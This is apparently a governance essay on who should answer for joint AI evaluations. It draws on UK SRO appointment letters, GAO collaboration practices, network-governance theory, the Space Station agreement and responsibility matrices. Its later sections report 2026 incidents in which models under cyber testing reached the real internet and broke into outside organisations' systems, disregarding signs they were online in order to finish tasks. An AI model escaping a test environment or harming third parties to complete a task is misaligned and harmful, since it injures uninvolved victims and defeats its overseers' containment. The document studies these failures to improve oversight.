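The government publishes the appointment letters of senior responsible owners (SROs), which helps a committee decide what to hold an SRO responsible for. The letters show which decisions she could take and which she had to refer to someone else. They also require her to escalate problems she cannot resolve. A fair committee would therefore ask whether she used her powers and gave warning in time, and would put its remaining questions to anyone who ignored the warning.

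But the letters also include much broader responsibilities. Jeans has "personal responsibility for the delivery of the programme", including its objectives and outcomes, although she depends on four ministries to achieve them. Her position also does not fit the Infrastructure and Projects Authority's own definition very well. The authority expects the accountable person to be able to say yes or no and to veto, whereas Jeans can only recommend that the programme stop.

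One remedy is to hold the people above the SRO to account as well. In its 2025 report, the National Audit Office notes that a single accountable department can struggle to make effective decisions on the largest projects when other departments disagree about what the projects are for. It recommends that those with the authority to make decisions also answer for how those decisions affect the project. The Treasury or NISTA could, for example, take a formal seat on the project's board. Before the 2012 London Olympics, a Cabinet committee chaired by the Prime Minister became the project's main decision-making body.

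This seems more realistic than giving SROs command over other ministries, whose own ministers and accounting officers already answer to Parliament for what happens there. But it depends on having somebody senior enough to bring into the discussion.

### The American alternative

GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023) is more open to shared leadership. GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal spending for the US Congress. It recommends eight practices to agencies that work together:

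- define common outcomes;
- ensure accountability;
- bridge organisational cultures;
- identify and sustain leadership;
- clarify roles and responsibilities;
- include the relevant participants;
- make use of each other's resources and information;
- put agreements in writing and keep them up to date.

GAO sees advantages in both models. A single leader centralises accountability and speeds up decisions, while shared leadership can win support from the agencies involved. Agencies that share leadership need to agree clearly on who does what. The US departments of Labor, Education, and Health and Human Services did this when they carried out a 2014 law on employment and training. Political appointees from all three led the work together, and a committee of career officials connected them to nine working groups. The groups drafted regulations and developed a common system for measuring performance,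 which is work that can usually wait until three leaders agree.

GAO based the eight practices on academic literature, its own earlier reports, and interviews with nine specialists and six experienced federal executives. It did not test whether projects with one leader do better than projects with several, so an AI safety partnership could follow all eight practices and still have to decide whether to appoint a single owner. The best guide seems to be how quickly the partners must make decisions. Shared leadership might suit the slow work of agreeing a common testing standard, but it would be risky during a live test.

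GAO also recommends that agencies judge individuals partly on how well they collaborate, and the British letters have no equivalent. When the Department of Agriculture was taking over an animal disease laboratory from the Department of Homeland Security, it included the success of the transfer in the performance standards of the leaders and staff involved. Jeans's letter sets objectives for her alone. Similar objectives for the officials she depends on in other ministries would give them a reason to help her.

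### A letter for the six-party evaluation

The six-party evaluation could model its own letter on the Synergy letter, with the heads of all six organisations signing and publishing it before any test begins. But the permanent secretaries who signed Jeans's letter serve one government, answer to one Parliament and draw on one Treasury, while the evaluation involves two governments and four companies. Its letter would have to establish by agreement several things that the permanent secretaries could take for granted.

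The scope should be narrow enough for one person to answer for. The letter would specify in advance what to test and when the final report is due. It could adapt the British distinction between implementation and policy by making the owner accountable for whether the test was sound and safe, and leaving each developer accountable for its own decision to release a model.

She should work on nothing else while tests are running and have a deputy with the same powers. Her appointment should last until all six parties have received the report and had a chance to question her about it. No single party should be able to remove her, or a developer that disliked the early findings could recall her to other duties. The parties could also follow GAO's advice and make cooperation with her a formal objective for the engineers and analysts she relies on.

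The owner's power to stop a test must be stronger than Jeans's power to stop Synergy. Jeans can recommend a stop to a board, which is adequate for deciding whether to abandon a software programme after several years, but not when a model is attacking a stranger's server. The letter should let the owner order a stop on her own judgement and telephone the victim without first asking the other five organisations. The contractor and developers should tell their staff in advance to obey an order to stop.

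The letter would also have to name a forum, because no parliamentary committee will summon her by default. It should specify who can question her, when they will do so, and what her employer will do if they find she acted badly. She should have the same right as the Home Office's SRO to disclose advice that others overruled, except for details that would help someone attack a computer system.

Finally, the six parties need to decide what happens when they cannot agree. Jeans can take a dispute to four accounting officers, who can take it to ministers, but the six signatories have no common superior. The letter can set default rules instead. If the parties disagree about restarting a test, it stays stopped. If they disagree about the findings at the deadline, the owner issues the report and records the disagreement in it.

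## Where the leader sits: among the members, in one member, or in a separate body

A published letter can give the owner of the six-party evaluation powers over all six organisations, but she may still work for one of them, for a committee of all six, or for a new body that they create. This choice determines whose staff she can instruct without asking permission and whose interests the other parties will suspect her of favouring.

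Most research on this question starts from the typology in Provan and Kenis's *Modes of Network Governance* (2008), which sorts networks by who runs the joint work. It covers networks of three or more legally independent organisations that pursue a common goal as well as their own.

- Under **shared governance**, the members make all the decisions together and no single member speaks for the network.
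- A **lead organisation** is a member that coordinates the main activities and decisions for everyone while carrying on with its own work. In community health, for example, the leader may be a hospital.
- A **separate coordinating body** exists only to run the network. It can be one person, or an office with a director, staff and a board of members. Companies in the wood industry used non-profit bodies of this kind to run two of their networks.

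A project can have or lack an accountable owner under any of these forms. Members that share governance can name one person to answer for a result, and a lead organisation can leave the work to a committee. But the form affects what an owner can do. In a lead organisation, she has colleagues she can instruct and a superior who can back her. Under shared governance, she has only the people the members lend her. The director of a separate body has her own staff, but in an AI project the members would still hold the models and probably the money.

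### Four conditions

Provan and Kenis argue that the best form depends on four conditions.

| Condition | Shared governance | Lead organisation | Separate coordinating body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Widespread among members | Thin, and centred on the leader | Moderate to widespread |
| Number of members | Few | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| Agreement on the joint goal | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
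| Need for central skills | Low | Moderate | High |

A lead organisation can work with little trust among the other members because it deals with each of them separately. A separate body needs rather more trust among members, since they have to supervise it together. Shared governance gets harder as membership grows because every member has to deal with every other. Six organisations form 15 pairs and ten form 45, whereas the lead organisation in a group of ten needs only nine relationships. Provan and Kenis suggest that shared governance works best with fewer than six to eight members, a rough figure they take from research on small groups.

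When members only partly agree on the goal, a lead organisation can make the decisions they cannot settle among themselves, though Provan and Kenis doubt that this will keep a network together for long. Central skills are those the network needs as a whole, such as resolving conflicts, checking quality or dealing with a funder. The network needs them more when one member's work depends on another's.

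Each form also has typical weaknesses. Shared governance includes everyone, but meetings wear people out, and a few members may do most of the work. A lead organisation is more efficient and gives outsiders somebody to deal with, but the other members may lose interest or find that the project increasingly serves the leader. A separate body tries to satisfy both members and outsiders, but often neglects one group until that causes a crisis. Lead organisations and separate bodies are both more stable than shared governance but slower to adapt.

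The evidence for this theory is still thin. In *Modes of network governance revisited* (2023), Van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues reviewed 184 empirical studies that cite it. Of these, 157 were case studies and 68 concerned health and social work. They concluded that researchers still lack systematic evidence on which form works under which conditions. The four conditions are therefore more useful as questions to ask than as a formula.

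### Choosing a form for the six-party evaluation

The evaluation has six members, which is right at the suggested limit for shared governance, so size gives little reason to prefer one structure over another. Trust favours a lead organisation, because the three developers would not want each other to see their models' weaknesses, but each might trust a state institute, which has no competing product. The weak agreement on goals also favours a lead organisation. All six members want a credible report, but they disagree about how realistic the tests should be and how long a release can wait.

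The need for central skills favours a separate body. One party's tasks run on another's network against a third party's model, so somebody has to keep the systems isolated and the questions secret. Provan and Kenis expect a form to work less well the more conditions it fails to match, but they do not say how to weigh one condition against another.

The time needed to set up a separate body probably rules it out here. Six organisations could easily spend longer creating a legal body and hiring its staff than running the evaluation. The effort would make more sense if they planned to test every new model for years. Developers have already created one such body, the Frontier Model Forum, and their planned standards body would be another.

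One of the two institutes looks like the best leader for a single evaluation. A developer would be judging its own model and its competitors', and the contractor would have to overrule its own customers. Choosing between the institutes could be awkward, because a developer may trust its own country's institute more than the other. One institute could supply the owner and the other the deputy.

The six could also jointly hire an independent person, who would be the smallest form of separate body. Nobody could accuse her of working for a rival, but she would have no staff of her own. Provan and Kenis call such a person a facilitator or broker. She would remain a coordinator unless the six gave her authority over specific decisions.

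### Unified command: several agencies, one operations chief

American emergency services use a form of shared governance for urgent decisions. The National Incident Management System sets common rules for federal, state and local responders. Under these rules, an emergency that falls to one agency normally has one incident commander. When several agencies have legal authority over the same emergency, each can supply a commander, and together they form a unified command. The commanders agree on one set of objectives and approve one action plan for the next period, often 12 or 24 hours. Each agency keeps its own legal authority and remains accountable for its own people.

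The commanders agree on one operations chief, who directs staff from every agency in carrying out the plan. At a chemical fire, for instance, the operations chief might come from the fire department and assign police officers to close certain roads, but this would not give the fire department general power over the police.

The six parties could copy this division of labour. Their representatives would agree each morning on what to test and which systems were off limits. One operations chief would run the test, stop it if necessary, and answer for how she ran it. The representatives would still share responsibility for the objectives, so if they chose a reckless test, the problem of many hands would recur among them.

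The responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed how much difference joint command might make. At the Pentagon, the Arlington County Fire Department led local, state and federal agencies under a common command system. The 9/11 Commission considered this response mainly a success, and credited the command system, the trust that the responders had built up beforehand and their regional approach to emergencies. In New York, the police and fire departments largely ran separate operations, and senior fire officers told the commission that they had lacked information from police helicopters. New York faced a much larger and more difficult emergency, so the comparison does not show how many lives a unified command would have saved there.

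People outside a unified command can also lose confidence in it. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, BP joined the Coast Guard in the command because the law made the company responsible for the clean-up. The Coast Guard had the final say, but many state and local politicians distrusted the arrangement and pressed for their own measures. A unified command for the six-party evaluation would include three developers whose models were being tested, and the public might object for the same reason.

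The approach also depends on the commanders agreeing. Firefighters and police officers at the same fire share an obvious purpose and can usually see the problem. Rival developers may see only part of the evidence, and a delay that worries an institute might suit a company that wants to finish its test run.

### The Space Station: a lead organisation with limited powers

The International Space Station has a lead organisation, but its partners limit what the leader can decide. In January 1998 the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries signed an agreement to build and run the station. The European countries act as one partner, so there are five partners in all. The agreement, a schedule to Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), gives the United States the "lead role" in overall management and coordination.

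NASA also signed a separate memorandum with each of the other partners, including one with the European Space Agency (ESA), the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (1998). This arrangement fits Provan and Kenis's description of a lead organisation at the centre of a set of two-way relationships.

Each partner owns the modules and equipment it supplies, keeps legal jurisdiction over them, and manages and pays for its own programme. NASA sets the overall safety requirements, in consultation with the others, and makes sure the parts work together. Each partner certifies that its own modules are safe, and NASA certifies the station as a whole. The agreement and the European memorandum set out different procedures for other decisions, depending on the subject.

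| Subject | Who decides first | What happens if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Design of a partner's own module, if it concerns nothing else and agreed documents do not cover it | That partner | No joint decision is necessary |
| Connections between modules, and the order of assembly | A control board chaired by NASA, which should seek consensus | The chair decides. ESA can appeal to a committee that it chairs jointly with NASA |
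| Operation and use of the station | A board of all five agencies, by consensus | The NASA chair can decide if time runs out. A partner can ask for formal consultations |
| Issues that are not mainly technical or about running the programme, such as political ones | The same board, by consensus | Only consultation and dispute settlement are available |
| An emergency in orbit for which no procedure exists | The partners, after consultation | NASA decides if there is no time or no consensus |

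NASA can therefore keep work moving but cannot force every decision on its partners. While an appeal or consultation is under way, ESA does not have to carry out the disputed decision on its own modules. The operations board also cannot take away rights that the memorandum gives a partner. But the modules have to fit together, so if NASA changed its side of a connection and ESA refused to change the other, neither could use the connection.

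The emergency clause includes no similar right to hold back. NASA can act to protect the crew and the station without waiting for consensus, but it must follow procedures that the partners agreed in advance, when they had time to debate them.

The space station's Commander is the nearest thing it has to a single owner. The Commander leads the crew as one team and is responsible for carrying out the mission programme and keeping the crew safe. A code of conduct gives the Commander authority to enforce safety procedures "on behalf of all the partners", and each partner must approve the code before it can send anyone to the station. Astronauts from different countries therefore know before launch whose instructions to follow.

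The partners also agreed not to sue each other for most damage. If a European module accidentally damaged an American one, for example, the United States could not claim compensation from the European governments, their contractors or their employees. Each government must make its own contractors accept the same waiver. The stated purpose is to encourage participation in space activity, presumably because few organisations would attach equipment to the station if one accident could make them liable for the whole station.

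Despite the waiver, injured people, the families of those killed, and partners harmed by wilful misconduct can still bring claims. Partners can also sue their own contractors and bring claims over intellectual property. Outsiders keep their rights under the international convention on damage caused by space objects, and the partners must consult promptly about how to share the cost of any such claim.

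### Why the partners accepted American leadership

The agreement does not record each government's reasons for accepting these terms, but several are fairly easy to infer. In 1984 the US president directed NASA to build the station and invited allies to take part, so they were joining an American programme that already had a leader.

They also got a lot in return. Europe kept 51% of the research space in its own laboratory, while NASA received 46.7% and Canada 2.3% in exchange for equipment and services the laboratory needed. Europe also received 8.3% of the shared resources available for research, such as power and crew time. Each partner could choose who used its share, and could sell or barter any of it. European ministers could reasonably see this as a better bargain than building an entire station themselves.

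Russia obtained more independence because it brought more experience of long missions. It kept all the research space in its own modules, and its control centre in Moscow shares command of the station with the American control centre. Partners with more to contribute can apparently negotiate a looser form of leadership, so a state institute should expect this if it tries to lead a project with the largest AI developers.

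The arrangement has lasted, and crews have lived on the station continuously since November 2000. But the other partners had little protection when the leader, NASA, changed its plans. The memorandum lists a habitation module and a crew rescue vehicle among NASA's contributions and makes a crew of seven conditional on them. The United States dropped both in the early 2000s after costs rose, and the resident crew did not grow beyond three until 2009. That left much less crew time for research than the other partners had expected. The agreement makes every partner's financial obligations depend on available funds, so the others could complain but could not compel NASA to build what it had promised.

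An institute leading the six-party evaluation could have similar powers. It could decide technical questions when the parties failed to agree by a deadline, but would have no vote on whether a developer releases its model. A developer could refuse to run its model in a test it considered unsafe, but nobody could refuse an order to stop. The parties would also need to decide who takes over if the institute loses its funding or its government withdraws it from the project.

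The parties to a shared project could agree not to sue each other over accidental damage, while an outsider whose server was damaged could still claim. This might persuade a small contractor to take part, but it would also weaken the contractor's financial reason to be careful. The waiver should therefore exclude at least deliberate misconduct, and perhaps gross carelessness. The forum would still need to question the contractor's conduct even if no other party could sue the contractor.

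### The International Network: shared governance with a coordinator

National AI institutes have chosen a much looser arrangement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it took its present name and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the coordinator's role as a supporting one. The coordinator can help the members agree on a programme, but the role gives the United Kingdom no authority over other countries'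 institutes.

Different members have led the network's joint testing exercises, depending on the subject. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, in November 2024. Singapore worked with Japan on the second, which tested models in ten languages. The third, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out tasks using tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI, the British institute, led the work on cybersecurity. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list the United States among the participants.

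Other participants describe the leadership of the third exercise slightly differently. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a leader alongside the United Kingdom and Singapore. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity evaluations. These accounts may all be correct, since running tests is different from leading the exercise. But if an agent had escaped, anyone it harmed might have struggled to work out whom to contact.

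The institute leading one part of an exercise can presumably propose the tasks and methods and organise the report. It has no evident way to make another institute take part, pay for more tests or accept the findings. The power to propose and organise is probably enough when each institute can run its share separately and compare the results later.

The same approach suits the network's work on common methods. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members completed their first guidance document around the time of their July meeting in Seoul. The document is for outside evaluators and covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper records. Individual institutes also wrote papers on open questions. Singapore wrote about how to test a complete AI system rather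 than just the underlying model, Canada about which information evaluators should share, and France about what to prioritise when resources are limited.

With ten members, the network is larger than Provan and Kenis would recommend for shared governance. It seems to manage by dividing the work into pieces that one institute can lead, and by producing advice that no member has to follow. A late paper does little harm to the other papers, but a live test on a shared network would be more demanding, because one institute's mistake could cause an emergency for every member within minutes.

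### The Alignment Project: leading without controlling all the money

UK AISI has a stronger position in the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control and making them behave as people intend. Schmidt Sciences, a charitable funder that backs the project, describes AISI as the project's leader. The fund opened in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million and had selected its first 60 projects, according to AISI. AISI also lists as backers the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, other charitable funders, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

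The selection process gives AISI considerable influence. In the first round, applicants applied through a British government website and had to pass eligibility and background checks. Research sponsors then spent four weeks helping the shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the final versions, and AISI told applicants the outcome.

But AISI does not control the other funders' decisions. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder may score applications by its own criteria. UK AISI's *How to apply* adds that the British grant agreement is not negotiable, while other funders may set different terms. AISI can therefore decide the timetable and the conditions attached to British money, but it probably cannot make Anthropic or Schmidt Sciences fund a project they dislike. The guidance does not state which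 person or body makes the final decision on each grant.

The support also comes in different forms. At the launch, the UK government offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and possible investment from private funders. A project might therefore need money from one backer and computing from another. AISI can try to assemble the package, but any backer can withhold its part.

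This is a reasonable way to run a grant programme. If the funders disagree about one proposal, the other projects can continue, and nobody needs emergency powers. Individual grants are also easy to check, because recipients normally receive payment each month after doing the work and reporting on their milestones, and the project team reviews a final report.

It is harder to say who answers for the whole collection of projects. Suppose the funders rejected several good proposals that might have exposed weaknesses in a backer's products. AISI could say that the companies were free to choose, and each company could say that another funder might have paid. A named owner could not force the funders to reconsider, but she could publish which funder supported each project, identify important subjects that none had covered, and explain what AISI had done to find money for those subjects.

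## Dividing duties, and the evaluations that reached real systems

Whoever leads a joint project, most of its work happens in organisations that the leader does not run, so the parties need a record of who does what. Project managers often use a responsibility matrix, a table with tasks down the side and parties across the top. Four letters fill the cells, which is why many people call it a RACI chart:

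- Responsible (R): this party does the task.
- Accountable (A): this party must explain how the task went and bears the consequences.
- Consulted (C): this party gives advice or information before anyone acts.
- Informed (I): this party hears about the task but has no say in it.

Every row should contain exactly one A (accountable). Nobody has to explain a failure if the row has no A, and two parties who both hold one can blame each other. Several parties can share the R (responsible), and one party can hold both the R and the A. The owner of the workstream still answers for the overall result, so a party with an A in one row answers to her for that task.

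The letters do not show how much authority each party has. The head of safety in the earlier example could have held the A for a test on a network that only the testing company could shut down. A C also does not show whether the party can block a decision or only comment on it. It helps to write next to each A what its holder can decide alone.

### By component, by phase or by function

The parties have to choose how to divide duties before they can record the division in a matrix. That choice determines where one organisation's work depends on another's.

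If the organisations divide the work by component, each builds and maintains its own part, as the Space Station's partners do with their modules. This suits organisations, such as AI developers, that own something valuable and do not want others handling it. Problems tend to arise where the parts meet. Even if a developer prepares its model carefully and a contractor builds its network carefully, they may have different beliefs about what the model can reach from that network.

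Dividing a project by phase puts one party in charge at a time. An institute might design an evaluation, a contractor might run it, and a second institute might write the report. This makes it fairly easy to work out who was in charge on a given date. The weak point is the handover, because later phases still depend on the designer's assumptions, even if nobody writes them down, and some of them go out of date.

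Under division by function, each party handles one kind of work, such as security or communications, across the whole project. Presidential Policy Directive 41, issued in July 2016, divided the US government's response to cyberattacks this way. The Department of Justice, mainly through the FBI, would lead the investigation of the attacker. The Department of Homeland Security would lead technical help for victims, such as finding weaknesses and limiting damage, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would lead intelligence support. A private company that was attacked remained in charge of its own systems.

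This keeps specialists together, but they all work on the same servers. Investigators may want to leave an intruder connected to learn who it is, while the people repairing the system would rather cut the connection at once. The directive provided for a joint group to coordinate the agencies in a significant incident, but it left their legal powers unchanged, so the agencies would still have to agree.

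### What went wrong between Anthropic and Irregular

The company Irregular tests unreleased models for several leading AI developers. The developers switch off some of the models' safeguards for these tests to measure what a model can do without them. In the exercises that went wrong, the model had to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that models being tested in Irregular's environment had used fairly basic techniques to break into the systems of three real organisations while trying to complete their exercises. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but their machines were online.

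Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two firms but doesn't explain what each had believed. Elsewhere in its account, it calls the fault a misconfiguration. A second engineer might catch a misconfiguration, but a misunderstanding between firms requires a written agreement about what the network should look like. In either case, the failure occurred where the two firms' work met, since Anthropic described the network and Irregular supplied it.

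Nobody noticed the break-ins for months. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began looking for break-ins on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have got online and found six in which a model had broken into a real system, four of them at the same organisation. On 27 July it told Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It reached two, and neither had detected anything.

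In September, Anthropic reported that its search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. This raised the total to seven runs and meant that the earliest break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### What each firm could have done

In its July account, Anthropic lists several precautions that might have prevented the incidents. Somebody could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, or monitored the logs in real time. Both firms could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Telling the model in the prompt that it was online might also have changed its behaviour. Anthropic describes these as measures on "both our side and our partner's", but does not specify which firm should have checked the routes.

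In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Casar (2026) asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". A completed matrix would have listed who was responsible for the review.

Reading transcripts afterwards would have been a poor substitute for checking the network first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. A reviewer who read a random 10% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9^6) of including at least one of the six bad ones, and a 1% sample would have reduced that to about 6%. The open connection existed in many more runs than those six, whether or not the model used it, so a network check had a much better chance of finding the fault.

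Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives practical reasons why its staff missed the problem. The company typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. Models left the exercise in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking exercise are full of suspicious activity anyway. Irregular also admits that, through an oversight, it gave an invented target company a name that matched a real website. It normally checks such names, but this site was little known.

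Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. The firms may be counting differently, but they investigated in parallel and published separately, and neither named a person in its account who could explain the discrepancy.

### The changes that followed

Anthropic wrote in July that many factors had contributed, but that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". By the end of August it had paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It resumed the evaluations after asking every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

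Test environments should have no internet access by default, and someone should verify this before every evaluation. Evaluators should confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its intended target may look for another. Prompts should state what is in bounds, and should tell the model not to use the internet instead of saying it has no access. An automatic monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds and alert a human.

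These practices turn most of the missing precautions into explicit duties. The rule about verifying the network still doesn't specify who does it or who confirms the result. Since the rules are addressed to outside partners, each evaluator will presumably check its own work. That is better than no check, but it leaves the developer relying on the same assurance as before.

Irregular went further and temporarily cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). This will make its tests less realistic.

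### One contractor, several developers

Other Irregular customers were affected besides Anthropic. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests. Within days, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had put one of Meta's models online, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

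Google confirmed its own case only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. Varghese and Cai, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, report that the break-ins happened in May and that Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google said it had made sure the three organisations knew and had worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. It also said it had seen no need to announce the incident publicly because its safety checks had worked as intended (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026).

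Each developer could see only its own runs, whereas Irregular could see everyone's. Anthropic contacted Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. That was reasonably quick, but it depended on Anthropic having looked. Developers that share a contractor should probably agree in advance that whichever finds a fault will tell the contractor at once, and that the contractor will warn the others.

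It was less clear who should notify the victims. Models from several of Irregular's customers attacked the same website, so its owner could have expected to hear from each developer and from Irregular. Anthropic contacted the organisations that its own models had entered. OpenAI reports that the affected parties were notified, but not who notified them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their contracts require AI developers and testing firms to report incidents that spread to them, but the owner of an obscure website is unlikely to have a contract with either.

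In a separate incident in July, one organisation, AISI, both ran the network and monitored it. AISI had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them how they were allowed to use it. According to OpenAI, AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and its staff contained the activity within roughly an hour. AISI took another six days to tell OpenAI. Unlike Irregular, AISI knew that its models were online, so comparing the two incidents is not a fair test of the two arrangements.

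### A matrix for the six-party evaluation

Suppose that one state institute supplies the owner of the six-party evaluation and the other supplies her deputy. Their matrix might look like this:

| Task | Owner (first institute) | Second institute | Contractor | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which systems the models may attack, and write this into the prompt | A, R | C | C | C |
| Write the exercises and check invented names against real websites | C | A, R | C | – |
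| Build a test network with no route to the internet | C | I | A, R | I |
| Verify isolation before each run | A | R | C | I |
| Set the safeguards on one developer's model | C | I | I | A, R (that developer) |
| Watch the logs during a run and raise the alarm | I | I | A, R | I |
| Stop a run | A | I | R | R |
| Telephone an outsider whose system a model has entered | A, R | I | I | I |

Three rival companies share the last column, so a plain A there would break the rule. The full version would need a separate safeguards row for each of the three models. No one is marked C for stopping a run or calling an outsider, because the owner's letter of appointment should let her do both without asking anyone.

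Anthropic and Irregular needed a row for "verify isolation before each run" in a responsibility matrix. If they had tried to fill it in at the start of 2026, each might have marked the other as accountable, or both might have claimed the role. To agree on a single name, they would have had to discuss what "isolated" meant for these tests, and that discussion would probably have exposed the misunderstanding.

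Building the network and verifying it are different duties, so the table would have needed a row for each. With only the row for building, Irregular could have taken the A, both firms could have agreed, and the table would have looked complete. Verification is easy to forget because it produces nothing when nothing is wrong.

In the six-party version, an engineer from the second institute checks the contractor's work, since people often overlook their own mistakes. The owner holds the A because she decides whether a run can start. For this to work, the contractor has to let the engineer inspect its systems, and the owner has to be able to postpone a run that nobody has checked. The agreement between the parties should include both powers, because assigning letters in a table does not grant them.

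A real project would need more rows. OpenAI has said that it will review how it handles scope, internet access, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and incident reporting in outside tests. But a table with hundreds of rows would be hard to use during a test, so it makes sense to concentrate on tasks that cross the boundary between organisations and leave each organisation to manage the rest.

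### Assumptions and missing rows

The test of exactly one A applies only to rows in the table, so a table that omits the verification of the network still passes. The people filling in the table are also likely to omit tasks they take for granted.

A listed task can still rest on a wrong assumption. Suppose the engineer finds an open internet connection and checks the design to see whether it belongs there. Irregular considers controlled internet access essential for some realistic tests, so an open connection is not obviously a fault. If the design is vague, she may conclude that the connection was intentional. Similarly, the designers believed the fictional company's name was unused, but even if they were right, someone could register the domain the next day.

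One remedy is to list each party's assumptions and give each assumption a row in the table of duties. If the prompt implies that a model is offline, somebody should check that it is. If the exercise needs a fictional target, somebody should search for the target's name again shortly before the run. Similarly, Irregular plans to document each exercise's setup and assumptions with its customers, and to review its evaluations before each run.

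This will find only the assumptions that people can put into words. Testing the arrangement directly may catch some of the others. One practice Anthropic wants its partners to adopt is a supervised trial in which the model tries to escape from the test environment and is told to stop and report if it succeeds.

The responsibility matrix also needed a row for the models' own behaviour. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that its models had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. The company had never tested how they would behave in an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But even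 if the matrix had covered isolation perfectly, nobody would have been responsible for how the models would behave if the isolation failed.

### Blameless review and the demand for an answer

Anthropic linked its decision to take responsibility for the fixes to a "blameless postmortem culture". Software companies borrowed this practice largely from aviation and medicine. After a failure, reviewers ask how the system allowed the mistake and try not to condemn the person who made it. The theory is that engineers who expect punishment will hide what they know. If an engineer keeps quiet about a route she left open because she expects to lose her job, investigators may spend weeks looking for it.

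There is a good case for this approach when two firms share a project. A search for the guilty party would have encouraged each firm to prove that the other should have checked. Anthropic acted as if it alone were responsible, so it could start on every fix within its reach before anyone had settled who was at fault. Irregular also had a reason to cooperate, and it told Axios that it appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency" (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). Meta's statement is more specific about whose mistake it was, but that emphasis gives Meta less to fix.

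But "as if" covers only the repairs. Anthropic did not name anyone who would answer for the missing check, and did not commit in that passage to paying for the damage. It also decided for itself what to publish. Casar complained that it had withheld the logs and failed to answer most of his questions fully. Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused the harm held the main evidence and examined it only after an unrelated event. An outsider could therefore have had a strong complaint without any way of finding out.

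Some critics also doubt that the failure was subtle enough to excuse everyone. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert quoted by Semafor, regards keeping models off the internet during testing as a matter of "basic control measures". Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) told Meta in a letter that misconfigurations with testing partners were unacceptable given the high stakes, and called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure.

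Anthropic's revised account gives both sides some support. The company corrected itself in public, which a firm preoccupied with blame might not have done. But its first version had attributed the incidents more to the shared test environment and less to its own models. Readers had only that version for about a month, until Anthropic acknowledged on 31 August that the incidents also reflected faults in the models' behaviour. Anthropic says it had accepted the models' stated beliefs too readily, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

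An outside investigator reduces this problem. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit evaluator, with wide access to transcripts and staff. Under a broader arrangement reported in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can publish its findings on incidents without the company's approval, although Anthropic can ask it to remove a few kinds of confidential information. METR can judge Anthropic's conduct, but it cannot fine the company or compensate a victim.

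The two demands are easier to reconcile if they apply to different people. Aviation's version of blameless review, called "just culture", protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who are grossly negligent or deliberately break rules. The six parties could adopt the same rule for their engineers and analysts, so that someone who left a route open and reported it promptly would keep their job. The owner would have less protection, and would have to explain to the forum whether anyone had the duty to check the network, whether she let the run start without that check, and what she did when she learned of the break-in. If the second institute's engineer had falsely confirmed that the network was sealed, that institute would have to explain why.

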